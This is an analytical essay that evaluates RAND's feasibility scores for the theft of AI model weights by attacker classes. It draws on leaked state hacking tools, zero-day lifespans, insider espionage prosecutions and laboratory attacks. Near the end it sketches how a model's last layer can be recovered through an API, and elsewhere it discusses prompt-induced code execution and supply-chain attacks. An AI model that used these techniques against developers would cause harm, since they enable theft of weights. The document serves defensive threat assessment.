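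### Eight methods or nine

RAND writes that eight methods are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5 (a score above 1). It repeats the count in its conclusion, where it describes the eight as threats that many companies may be overlooking. The table contains nine such rows: built-in backdoors, model extraction, side channels, evading physical access control, penetrating hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, candidate placement and organisational leverage.

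Most likely, RAND counted only the eight methods that become feasible at OC4 and left out military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. Nine is correct by the wording of the sentence. The difference matters little to a company deciding what to defend against next, because few companies can do much to stop a military takeover.

RAND's summary has a third figure, "about a dozen" methods that are infeasible for nonstate attackers but feasible for states. If nonstate means OC1 to OC3, the strict count is again nine. A looser count gives eleven methods, those that score 1 or 2 for OC3 and 4 or 5 for OC5, but RAND does not say that it counted this way. Anyone quoting a number from the report should count the rows and state the threshold.

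### The rows with asterisks

Seven rows have an asterisk: all five AI-specific methods, social engineering, and password guessing and cracking. The asterisk doesn't indicate whether the scores are likely to rise or fall. Social engineering and model extraction are in the table at the start of this section, and the other five are below.

| Row with an asterisk | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
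| Password guessing and cracking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompts that make a model run an attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scores for social engineering are more likely to rise than fall. RAND expected personalised fraudulent emails to be among the first attacks that AI tools would improve, because language models were already automating the tailoring of each message to its target. Automation would matter most for OC1 and OC2, whose scores still have room to rise. The scores for passwords could rise or fall, because faster computers help the attacker while logins that need no password help the defender.

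The scores in the AI-specific rows could also rise or fall. RAND considers machine-learning software less secure than other software because it develops quickly and relies on a lot of outside code, much of it unaudited. The scores for finding flaws in this software might fall as it matures. Model extraction and distillation depend on how well attackers learn to exploit a model's answers, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about extraction. RAND also left open whether part of a model's weights would be useful to a thief. If so, extraction would be more valuable and more attackers would be willing to try it, even if the technique didn't improve.

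An asterisk is a warning about how long a score will last, not a measure of how sure the experts were of it. Side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale drew some of the widest disagreement, but neither row has an asterisk.

### Why RAND thinks the scores may be too low

RAND lists several reasons its assessments may underestimate the threat. It assumes that some attack methods are unknown to security experts, particularly those that states use. Two past cases support this assumption. Academic researchers publicly described differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, already knew about it. The export version of TETRA, a standard that encrypts police radio in many countries, contained a backdoor from 1995 that became public only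 in 2023.

Each of the 190 scores is for a known method, so an unknown method would make the table incomplete but wouldn't make any score wrong. A developer that brought all 38 rows down to a 1 for OC5 could still lose its weights to a method that isn't listed. Defences that work regardless of how the attacker got in, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave the building, also protect against methods missing from the table.

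New tools affect the scores. RAND expects them to make existing attacks accessible to more people, and some already have. RAND reports that criminals rent out a phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication (logins that need a second proof of identity) for $400 a month, and that a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180. Both are within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation. When a technique becomes a product, its scores for less capable attackers should rise, while its OC5 score may already be at the maximum.

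These reasons and the state operations that nobody has detected all point towards higher scores. A developer with better defences than the average company can lower its own scores, but by less in the right-hand columns. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

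## Leaked state hacking tools as evidence about the strongest attackers

The experts who advised RAND agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 operations could do than about OC4 and OC5. Only six of the 32 people RAND interviewed were national security officials who specialised in information security. They knew of state operations that had never become public, but presumably couldn't describe them in any detail. If one of them rated a state operation 4 and a security chief at an AI company rated it 2, the security chief would have had to take the higher rating on trust.

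Outsiders can check some of this for themselves because documents or tools from inside state hacking programmes have leaked several times since 2013.

| Leak | Became public | Whose capability | Who released it | Rows it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence budget papers | August 2013 | American spy agencies | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor | None directly, but it shows the scale of state work |
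| Equipment catalogue from about 2008 | December 2013 | NSA | Not publicly known | Portable devices, equipment the company uses |
| Shadow Brokers files | August 2016 to April 2017 | NSA, reportedly | A group that nobody has publicly identified | Zero-days, then flaws with a patch |
| Vault 7 | March 2017 | CIA | Joshua Schulte, a former CIA engineer, through WikiLeaks | Both zero-day rows |
| i-Soon files | February 2024 | A contractor for Chinese ministries | Not publicly known | Social engineering, zero-days at scale |

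RAND disregarded any expert's score that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. A leaked tool can therefore rule out a score of 1, but it can hardly rule out a 5, because the agency may have a better tool that did not leak.

### What the American leaks exposed

The budget papers showed that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants" in other people's equipment. RAND says that OC5 operations are infrequent even for the most advanced states, and that the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Most of the 231 were therefore probably OC4 or smaller.

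Spending figures also suggest that the largest operations are rare. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, which would pay for fewer than four operations at OC5's $1 billion ceiling. This comparison is rough because an operation that large spreads its costs over years and intelligence agencies have their own budgets. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber operations, so a single operation at the ceiling would cost more than the country spends in a year.

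The Vault 7 files showed that in 2017 the CIA had zero-days for iPhones and Android phones, for Windows, MacOS and Linux computers, for several makes of router, and for the main web browsers. Employees of an AI company use most of these products every day, and many servers run Linux. The list supports RAND's scores of 5 for OC4 and OC5 on individual zero-days. It also supports high scores for zero-days at scale, because covering so many products takes a large collection of flaws. The files are weaker evidence about a well-guarded weight store, where the last barrier may be specialised hardware that few other targets have.

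Leaks can also reveal failures. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers only a 2 for building backdoors into access control systems, and RAND cites the NSA's mixed record with such backdoors, which the Snowden documents partly revealed.

None of these leaks shows how often the tools worked. A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) proves that an agency could get into some machines running a given product. RAND's scores also depend on whether the company uses that product, whether access to the machine helps an attacker reach the weights, and whether the agency would risk using the tool. An analyst can use Vault 7 to reject a score of 1, but it gives little basis for choosing between a 4 and a 5.

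The evidence is also old, and most of it is American. Most of the flaws in the 2017 files are probably useless by now, but the same people and money can produce replacements. For other countries, analysts mostly have to rely on malware that somebody caught. They can reasonably assume that China and Russia have comparable tools, but no leak shows the full range of either country's best work.

### How long a capability stays secret

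*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, measured how long zero-day vulnerabilities stay secret. The data came from a group of vulnerability researchers given the pseudonym BUSBY. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the data covered 2002 to 2016, some members of the group had worked for nation-states, and more than half of the flaws were still not public.

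The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* gives a likely range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. RAND, citing the same study in 2024, gives a median of five years.

These figures are close to what a constant yearly risk of exposure would produce. With an average life of 6.9 years, each flaw would have a 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent, chance of exposure in any year. Half the flaws would be exposed within 4.8 years, and a quarter would survive beyond 9.6. On this model, an old zero-day is about as likely to be exposed in the coming year as a new one. The Intercept (2017) reported that a flaw's severity did not help to predict its life, and neither did how widely available the affected program was.

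The average life of a zero-day can also be used to check the row for zero-days at scale. RAND's example of a dangerous attacker has 50 zero-days. At an average life of 6.9 years, keeping a steady 50 takes about seven new ones a year (50 ÷ 6.9). Buying seven at the top market price of $2.5 million each would cost about $18 million. That is more than the budget of an OC4 operation, but an agency that uses the same collection in hundreds of operations could afford it. The agency could also build its own exploits, since the group took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. The real cost may be higher, because each use of a zero-day risks exposing it and a busy agency would lose its flaws faster.

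Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study's dataset is small and possibly idiosyncratic. The study also measures how long a flaw takes to become public, so it can miss cases where a rival agency found the same flaw in secret. This gap matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it, but less to an AI developer, who is exposed either way.

A separate RAND study of public vulnerability records found much shorter average life spans. Flaws in companies' central IT systems had the longest average, 1,115 days, or about three years. The two studies may define life span differently. Public records also leave out flaws that are still secret, and more than half of BUSBY's flaws were still secret.

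Other state secrets have lasted much longer. The United States knew during the Second World War that equipment leaks information through its emissions, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the encrypted messages of dozens of countries over several decades.

In 2012 researchers found that the makers of Flame, a piece of spying malware, had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a weakness in an old cryptographic function. The certificate made malicious software look like Microsoft's own. Academics had demonstrated this kind of attack in 2008, so the public knew about the weakness for four years before learning that anyone had used it in a real operation. However, cryptographers later concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the technique.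 An expert who in 2011 considered the attack impractical outside a laboratory would have scored it too low. The case is relevant to the rows for flaws in encryption and for secret material that undermines a protocol.

### What the public record leaves out

RAND warns that known cases understate both how often the strongest attackers carry out advanced attacks and how feasible those attacks are. The point about frequency is easy to accept. Google's security researchers have counted an average of about 30 zero-days a year that attackers were already using when they were detected. One trading platform for zero-days claims to have received more than 15,000 submissions over eight years, or nearly 1,900 a year. The platform has a reason to exaggerate, and some buyers may never use what they buy. But if only one submission in 20 were real, that would still be about 94 a year through a single platform,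 three times the number Google counted in use everywhere.

Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, since nobody writes about a phishing email that an employee deleted. But operations usually become public because somebody caught them, and an attacker who gets caught has often lost access before finishing. The hidden operations therefore probably include more complete successes than the known ones. The bias must also differ between attack methods. An armed break-in would be hard to hide whether it succeeded or failed, while a successful bribe might never come to light, so the public record is a better guide to physical attacks than to human-intelligence ones.

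Even a detected operation can remain partly secret. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders hid a backdoor in updates that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, and that the public still doesn't fully know what they took. The case is strong evidence for the supply chain rows, but it doesn't show how hard it would have been for the intruders to copy a file of several terabytes.

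### What ordinary state work costs

The i-Soon files describe a much more routine kind of state hacking. i-Soon is a Chinese company that broke into computers for the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security and other agencies. In February 2024 somebody published some of its internal documents. *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by the security company SentinelOne, called their authenticity undecided. Other experts who reviewed the files thought they were genuine, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). In 2025 the US Department of Justice made public its *Sealed Indictment* of eight i-Soon employees and two police officers, which describes a similar business, though its allegations have not been proven in court.

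i-Soon's prices were low. According to the indictment, it charged the ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the leaked files put the price of hacking Vietnam's economy ministry at $55,000, and the Star Tribune reported that a local government in southwest China paid less than $15,000 for access to a website of Vietnam's traffic police.

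On RAND's scale, a job with a budget of $10,000 to $75,000 is above OC2 and near the bottom of OC3, even though the customer is the security ministry of a leading cyber power. Knowing that an attack is state-sponsored is therefore a poor guide to its attacker class. The company as a whole looks more like an OC4 operation, with over 100 employees at times and tens of millions of dollars in revenue in 2021. But it spread those resources over work for at least 43 bureaus, so each job had far fewer.

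These figures are prices, and the cost of a hack could be higher or lower. i-Soon charged for inboxes it had opened, so unless it was losing money, those payments also had to cover its failed attempts. Competition may also have pushed prices down. The Record quotes one analyst who thought the chats showed a company struggling to find contracts, even in third-tier cities. It also quotes Dakota Cary of SentinelOne, who thought the $55,000 price reflected the target's security. A well-defended AI company would presumably cost much more to hack, so $55,000 is not a good estimate of the price of stealing a frontier model.

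A contractor may also be able to do more than its budget suggests. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that chat records in the files showed the Ministry of Public Security giving companies access to proofs of concept for zero-days. RAND had already inferred from China's reporting rule that the government sees most flaws found in the country before anyone patches them. The chats suggest that some of these flaws then reach private contractors, which would give a small operation tools it could not afford. But i-Soon's executives debated how to obtain them, so contractors evidently did not get them automatically. BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, describes the whole system in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) as the industrialisation of cyber espionage.

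The i-Soon case is also unusual because some of its failures are public. In October 2017, its employees sent fraudulent emails linking to a fake login page to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, without success. In May 2018, a former employee tried the same method on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and one of its agencies, and also failed, partly because the agency required a second proof of identity at login. The leaked chats mention NATO but show no sign of a successful hack there.

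These failures look odd given that RAND's experts rated social engineering 5 for OC3, OC4 and OC5. If each of 100 recipients had an independent 3 percent chance of falling for the email, the chance that none of them would is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Either the agency's staff were far more careful than that, or one defence, such as an email filter, protected them all. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would apply to a well-run company too.

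Two failures don't refute a score that allows for one operation in five failing. Both targets were government bodies, while RAND's scores are for an average technology company. The indictment also describes successes, including access to about 200 email addresses at a large American religious organisation. Prosecutors chose these cases for a trial, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, the emails to the Department of Commerce show how much can depend on one setting. RAND's average company also uses multifactor authentication, but i-Soon sold software that could get past it in some cases.

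Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how different a top-priority operation can be. It used at least four zero-days. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the people behind it set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and attacked five vendors beforehand. Security companies found the zero-days by analyzing the code in 2010, but the report about the mechanic appeared only in 2019. If the report is right, this one operation used methods from at least four rows of the grid: zero-days, vendors with access, direct physical access and air-gapped networks.

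### How tools reach weaker attackers

EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing, is the best-known hacking tool leaked from a state. The NSA reportedly found the flaw years before the public learned of it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June it helped spread NotPetya, a destructive program that cost its victims more than $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and reused them on others, so it could spread to patched computers too.

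While EternalBlue was secret, it belonged in the row of RAND's grid for individual zero-days, where amateurs score 1. By the time the Shadow Brokers released it, it had moved to the row for flaws with a patch, where amateurs score 3. Neither row's scores had to change, but amateurs who could never have found the flaw now had a tool built by one of the world's most capable agencies, and it worked on any machine whose owner had not installed the patch.

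WannaCry and NotPetya are weaker evidence about amateurs than they seem. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so states probably carried out the two most damaging attacks that used the leaked exploit. Criminals also used it, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The attacks show that anyone could use the tool within weeks of its release, but they are little evidence of how well an amateur would have done with it against a particular company.

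Tools can also spread without a public leak. A Chinese state group obtained and used an NSA exploit known as EpMe at least four years before anyone discovered it. Nevo points out that OC4 and OC5 attackers could also get a continuous supply of new flaws by breaking into the channels through which researchers report them to software makers. Private companies sell such tools too. The Israeli company NSO Group had an exploit that for years let its clients run malware on any iPhone without the owner knowing. A client needs money and NSO's consent, but little skill of its own.

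Some capabilities get cheaper simply because the technology does. The NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 listed a USB plug with a hidden radio that let an operator reach a computer from a distance. It cost about $1 million for 50, or $20,000 each, which is 20 times the budget of an OC1 operation. A cable that does a similar job today costs $180, which an OC1 operation can easily afford.

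## Espionage prosecutions as evidence about insiders

Leaked hacking tools provide little evidence about the rows of RAND's grid in which the attacker works through a person. RAND scores bribes and cooperation 1-1-4-4-5, extortion the same, and candidate placement 1-1-1-3-5. The experts' answers about human intelligence varied widely, and only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats. Criminal cases offer an outside check, because prosecutors have to show who approached whom, what the employee took and when.

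The table sorts seven cases by RAND's rows and attacker classes. The last column separates convictions from charges and from civil claims, which are one side's allegations.

| Employee and company | Who took the first step | What the employee took | RAND row | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Ding himself, as far as the trial showed | Documents on AI supercomputers | Bribes and cooperation | OC3 | Convicted of theft, appealing |
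| Peter Williams, L3Harris | Apparently Williams himself | Hacking tools | Bribes and cooperation | OC3 | Pleaded guilty |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Li himself, xAI claims | Files about its Grok model | Bribes and cooperation | OC3 | Civil claim |
| Engineers at the chipmaker TSMC | A former colleague who had joined a supplier | Pictures of process documents | Bribes and cooperation | OC3 | Charged in August 2025 |
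| Two employees of Twitter | A Saudi official | Data on users | Bribes and cooperation | OC4 | One convicted, one fled |
| An engineer at GE Aviation | A Chinese intelligence officer | Nothing that GE had not cleared | Bribes and cooperation | OC4 | Officer convicted |
| Remote workers at over 300 US companies | North Korea | Mostly wages, sometimes data | Candidate placement | OC4 | American helper convicted |

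### Employees who started on their own

Ding's case is the closest to a theft from an AI developer. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

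Google discovered the earlier uploads only around the turn of 2024, after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. He had copied files for about a year, and then kept them for months, without anyone stopping him. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China promoting the company.

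In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that the trial had produced no sign of government ties among the people Ding worked with in China. The evidence suggested only that Ding later hoped to make money from the theft.

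The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

A table based on the department's January statement would have counted Ding's case as evidence of state espionage, but by September it was evidence about an employee who wanted to start a business. Even if the espionage counts had stood, they would not have proved a state operation. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The timing also suggests that nobody recruited Ding to start the theft. The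 uploads began the month before his talks with a first Chinese start-up, which the department dates to around June 2022, and several months before the start-up offered him a job, according to Mint.

In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they don't justify moving the case back into a state column.

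Williams was more senior, and he had a buyer. He was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of its tools to a Russian broker over about three years, for more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency. A judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison in February 2026. On the same day, the State Department sanctioned the broker, which trades as Operation Zero, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

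The claim against Li is much less certain. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for its competitor OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI too, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Engineers often move between AI companies, and a company that loses one has commercial reasons to sue, so claims like these are weaker evidence than a conviction or a guilty plea.

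These cases fit RAND's score of 4 for OC3, but partly because that score is for the most capable member of the class. For attacks that rely on an insider's cooperation, that member is an employee who has already decided to help. Once someone like Ding has decided, the only question is whether he can copy the files. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether a criminal gang could persuade a loyal employee, which is what a developer would want to know about an OC3 attacker outside the company.

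### Employees whom somebody recruited

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, spent years approaching experts at aviation companies under false names. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university and received $3,500 and his travel costs. The FBI learned of the trip, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for details of GE's composite fan blades and a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and GE helped the FBI prepare harmless answers. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he came to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

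Xu's method matches RAND's warning that a recruiter need not reveal who they work for, since the engineer thought at first that he was dealing with a university. But Xu's operation failed, and the public knows about it only because the FBI took it over while it was running.

The Saudi operation at Twitter worked for longer. An official cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, who managed relations with media partners in the Middle East, and gave him a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Another employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government. Twitter confronted Alzabarah that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges, and he received a prison sentence of three and a half years. He appealed as far as the US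 Supreme Court, whose *Joint Appendix* (2026) contains the earlier rulings.

In the TSMC case, prosecutors in Taiwan say that a former TSMC engineer who had joined a local unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, asked former colleagues still at TSMC for material on its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. The colleagues allegedly photographed documents so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win orders. TSMC's own monitoring detected unusual access to files. Prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years for the three men they first charged. They did not allege that a foreign government had directed the theft, so the case belongs in OC3.

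Bribing an insider can cost little. One of the two American sailors RAND cites for the bribery row took less than $15,000 from a Chinese intelligence officer over nearly two years. That is only a little above the $10,000 limit of an OC2 operation, and the GE engineer's fee was well below it. RAND nevertheless scores bribery 1 for OC2. The cases suggest this is because a lone criminal lacks Xu's supply of plausible invitations and the years he had to find someone who would accept one.

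None of the seven cases involves extortion. RAND's examples for the extortion row are accusations that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers and that China coerced exiles abroad, and neither involves a company's staff. Employees who give in to a threat have broken the law and still fear the person who made it, so few are likely to report it. The score of 4 for OC3 is therefore based almost entirely on expert judgement.

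### Planted hires

RAND gives three examples of candidate placement. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who rose high in British intelligence, and Marcus Klingberg, who passed Israeli weapons research to the Soviet Union, both worked for governments. The third, Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin, is the only company employee RAND names in these three rows. Officers stopped her at a Chicago airport in 2007 with a one-way ticket to China and more than 1,000 company documents. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage. She had joined Motorola about nine years before the theft, and nobody proved that anyone had placed her there. Like Ding, she fits better among employees who acted on their own.

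Another of RAND's examples, the Ana Montes case, belongs in the placement row but appears under bribes and cooperation. Montes spied for Cuba inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency for 16 years, and according to the FBI, Cuban intelligence had already recruited her when she started work there in 1985. Moving these two cases would not change any score, but it would leave the placement row with no example from a private company.

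North Korean remote workers apply for IT jobs under stolen or false identities. Helpers in the United States keep the laptops that employers send, so the workers appear to be in the country. Christina Chapman, a helper in Arizona, took part in a scheme that got workers into more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2023 and brought in over $17 million. The FBI searched her home in October 2023, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Most of these workers work to earn wages for the North Korean government, but some take data. In a separate case, prosecutors said somebody abroad used a worker's company laptop in early 2024 to access technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

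These hires make RAND's score of 1 for OC3 look low if the attacker only has to get an agent onto the payroll. A criminal gang could probably organise the stolen identities, the few accomplices and the people who can do the work. But RAND also requires the hire to bring the attacker closer to the weights, and a contractor who maintains a company's website may never get access to anything that matters. Chapman's indictment also describes three generally unsuccessful attempts to get workers hired at two US government agencies. This suggests that ordinary vetting defeats the method in some places, though a company that hires people it has never met in person may not vet them.

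### Documents are much smaller than weights

No defendant in these cases took model weights. Ding's 2,000 pages were the largest collection in the table that prosecutors measured in pages. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the collection would come to about 6 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is roughly 170,000 times as large. Even if diagrams and formatting brought each page to a megabyte, the model would still be 500 times as large as the whole collection.

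Limits on how much data can leave a developer's servers would hardly have hindered Ding, but they might stop an insider who tried to copy the weights. These cases are therefore better evidence about stealing ideas than about stealing weights, and Ding's success does not justify a higher feasibility score for stealing weights.

The cases do apply to the earlier steps of a theft. An insider can hand over a password, a network plan or a key, all smaller than the files Ding copied, and RAND counts this as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Williams's theft of eight tools shows how much harm a small amount of stolen material can do when the buyer knows how to use it.

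### Why counting cases does not give a success rate

RAND's scores are success rates, so calculating one requires both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Court records give neither, because they cover only detected thefts that a prosecutor decided to charge, plus a few attempts like Xu's. Most rejected approaches and undetected thefts never reach a court.

In the invented example below, courts have convicted ten employees of taking bribes and delivering files. These convictions could have come from three very different situations.

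| What happened | Employees approached | Employees who delivered | Convicted | Success per approach | Score at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few approaches, most of them successful | 20 | 14 | 10 | 70 percent | 4 |
| Many approaches, few of them successful | 500 | 14 | 10 | 3 percent | 1 |
| Many approaches, most successful, few detected | 500 | 350 | 10 | 70 percent | 4 |

The number of convictions is C = N × s × d, where N is the number of approaches, s the share that succeed and d the share of successes that end in a conviction. The court record shows only C, so any value of s is consistent with it if the analyst is free to choose N and d.

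RAND also scores whole operations, which may include approaches to many employees. If an agency approached 30 employees of the same company, each with an independent 2.8 percent chance of agreeing, it would recruit at least one with probability 1 − 0.972³⁰, or 57 percent. An operation could thus score a 3 even if each approach would nearly always fail.

Investigators sometimes learn the number of attempts, for instance when they seize a recruiter's messages or a company reports every suspicious job application. Such figures would be more useful to an analyst than another ten convictions, but each covers only one recruiter or company.

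### Changes in whom prosecutors charge

The share of thefts that reach a court also changes with policy. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to pursue trade-secret theft and espionage linked to China. Journalists at MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of the others were about whether academics had disclosed their ties to China. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

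The department ended the programme in February 2022 after a review. The official in charge, Matthew Olsen, said he had not found that bias drove the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of different standards for people with ties to China. A graph of China-related cases by year would rise after 2018, but an analyst could not tell from it whether theft or investigation had increased. Case counts for every year would also under-represent thefts for countries that prosecutors watch less closely.

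Similar doubts arose in Ding's case, which began two years after the programme ended. Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024) reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. A later entry reports that in June he called their claim that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "dubious". He still let the charges go to trial, and the jury took three hours to convict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

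The bias therefore affects how cases are classified as well as their number. A theft by an engineer with a start-up in Beijing is more likely to be recorded as espionage than the same theft by an engineer with a start-up in Berlin. In RAND's grid, this would wrongly move evidence from the OC3 column to OC4 or OC5. The safest rule is to assign a case to a state column only if there is evidence that an official directed or paid the employee, as there was in the Xu and Twitter cases.

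### What the 2026 panel thought of human intelligence

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence first among threats to algorithmic insights and overwhelmingly agreed that insiders were among the main risks. Only three of the 20 had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, though this was a larger share than among RAND's 32 interviewees, two of whom specialized in insider threats.

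They list more methods than RAND, adding seduction, former employees and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation. This helps explain why they rated human threats highly feasible even for OC1, while RAND gave bribery, extortion and placement a 1 each for that class.

The prosecutions support the panel's concern more directly than they support RAND's scores for weights, because Ding and the TSMC engineers took, or allegedly took, technical know-how. But they don't fully match that concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 indictment whose details match Ding's case, although he copied the files while he still worked at Google. The panel was also particularly worried about staff who accidentally reveal secrets in casual conversation or in a conference talk. Such leaks almost never lead to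 a criminal charge, so even a complete set of court records would contain almost no evidence about them.

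## Laboratory demonstrations and attacks seen in use

For several rows of RAND's grid, much of the evidence comes from researchers who made an attack work under conditions they chose, rather than from leaked tools and court cases, which come from attacks on real targets.

RAND listed an attack method if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was nascent but likely, or if several experts reported secret cases. Where RAND had no direct case to cite, it gave a similar one. For model extraction, it cited COMP128-1, an algorithm that authenticated mobile phones. Attackers could work out its secret key by querying it repeatedly, although its designers had tried to prevent this.

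A laboratory demonstration does not qualify a method by itself, but it may lead experts to judge the method nascent but likely. The majority could be only a few people, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. One real success against any kind of digital system is enough to give a method a row, so qualifying doesn't determine how high the scores in that row should be.

### How far a demonstration should move a score

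A demonstration reduces doubt about whether a technique works. RAND's scores also depend on whether the attacker can get into position to use it and would accept the risk. Leaving aside whether the target has the weakness, an analyst can write:

P(success) = P(the technique works) × P(the attacker can and will use it, given that it works)

In the invented example below, both methods start with a score of 1, and then researchers show beyond doubt that each technique works.

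| Invented method | Chance that the technique works, before | Chance that the attacker can and will use it | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic technique, easy to get into position | 20 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent (score 1) | 50 percent (score 3) |
| Familiar technique, hard to get into position | 90 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent (score 1) | 10 percent (score 1) |

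Evidence of the same quality adds two points to one score and nothing to the other, so the analyst has to know why a score was low before changing it.

Real demonstrations rarely remove all doubt, because researchers choose the chip, the model and the settings, and they seldom publish attempts that failed.

### Recovering weights without touching the file

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's production models through the API that customers' programs use to send requests. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, reports that the attack cost less than $20 and that the researchers estimated it would cost less than $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

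The attack worked because of the shape of the model's last layer, which turns a list x of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In symbols, z = Wx, where z is the list of scores and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. Since l is much larger than h, every z the model can produce lies in an h-dimensional subspace of the l-dimensional space of scores. An attacker with enough responses can work out h and then W, up to a change of coordinates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the remaining ambiguity to little more than a rotation.

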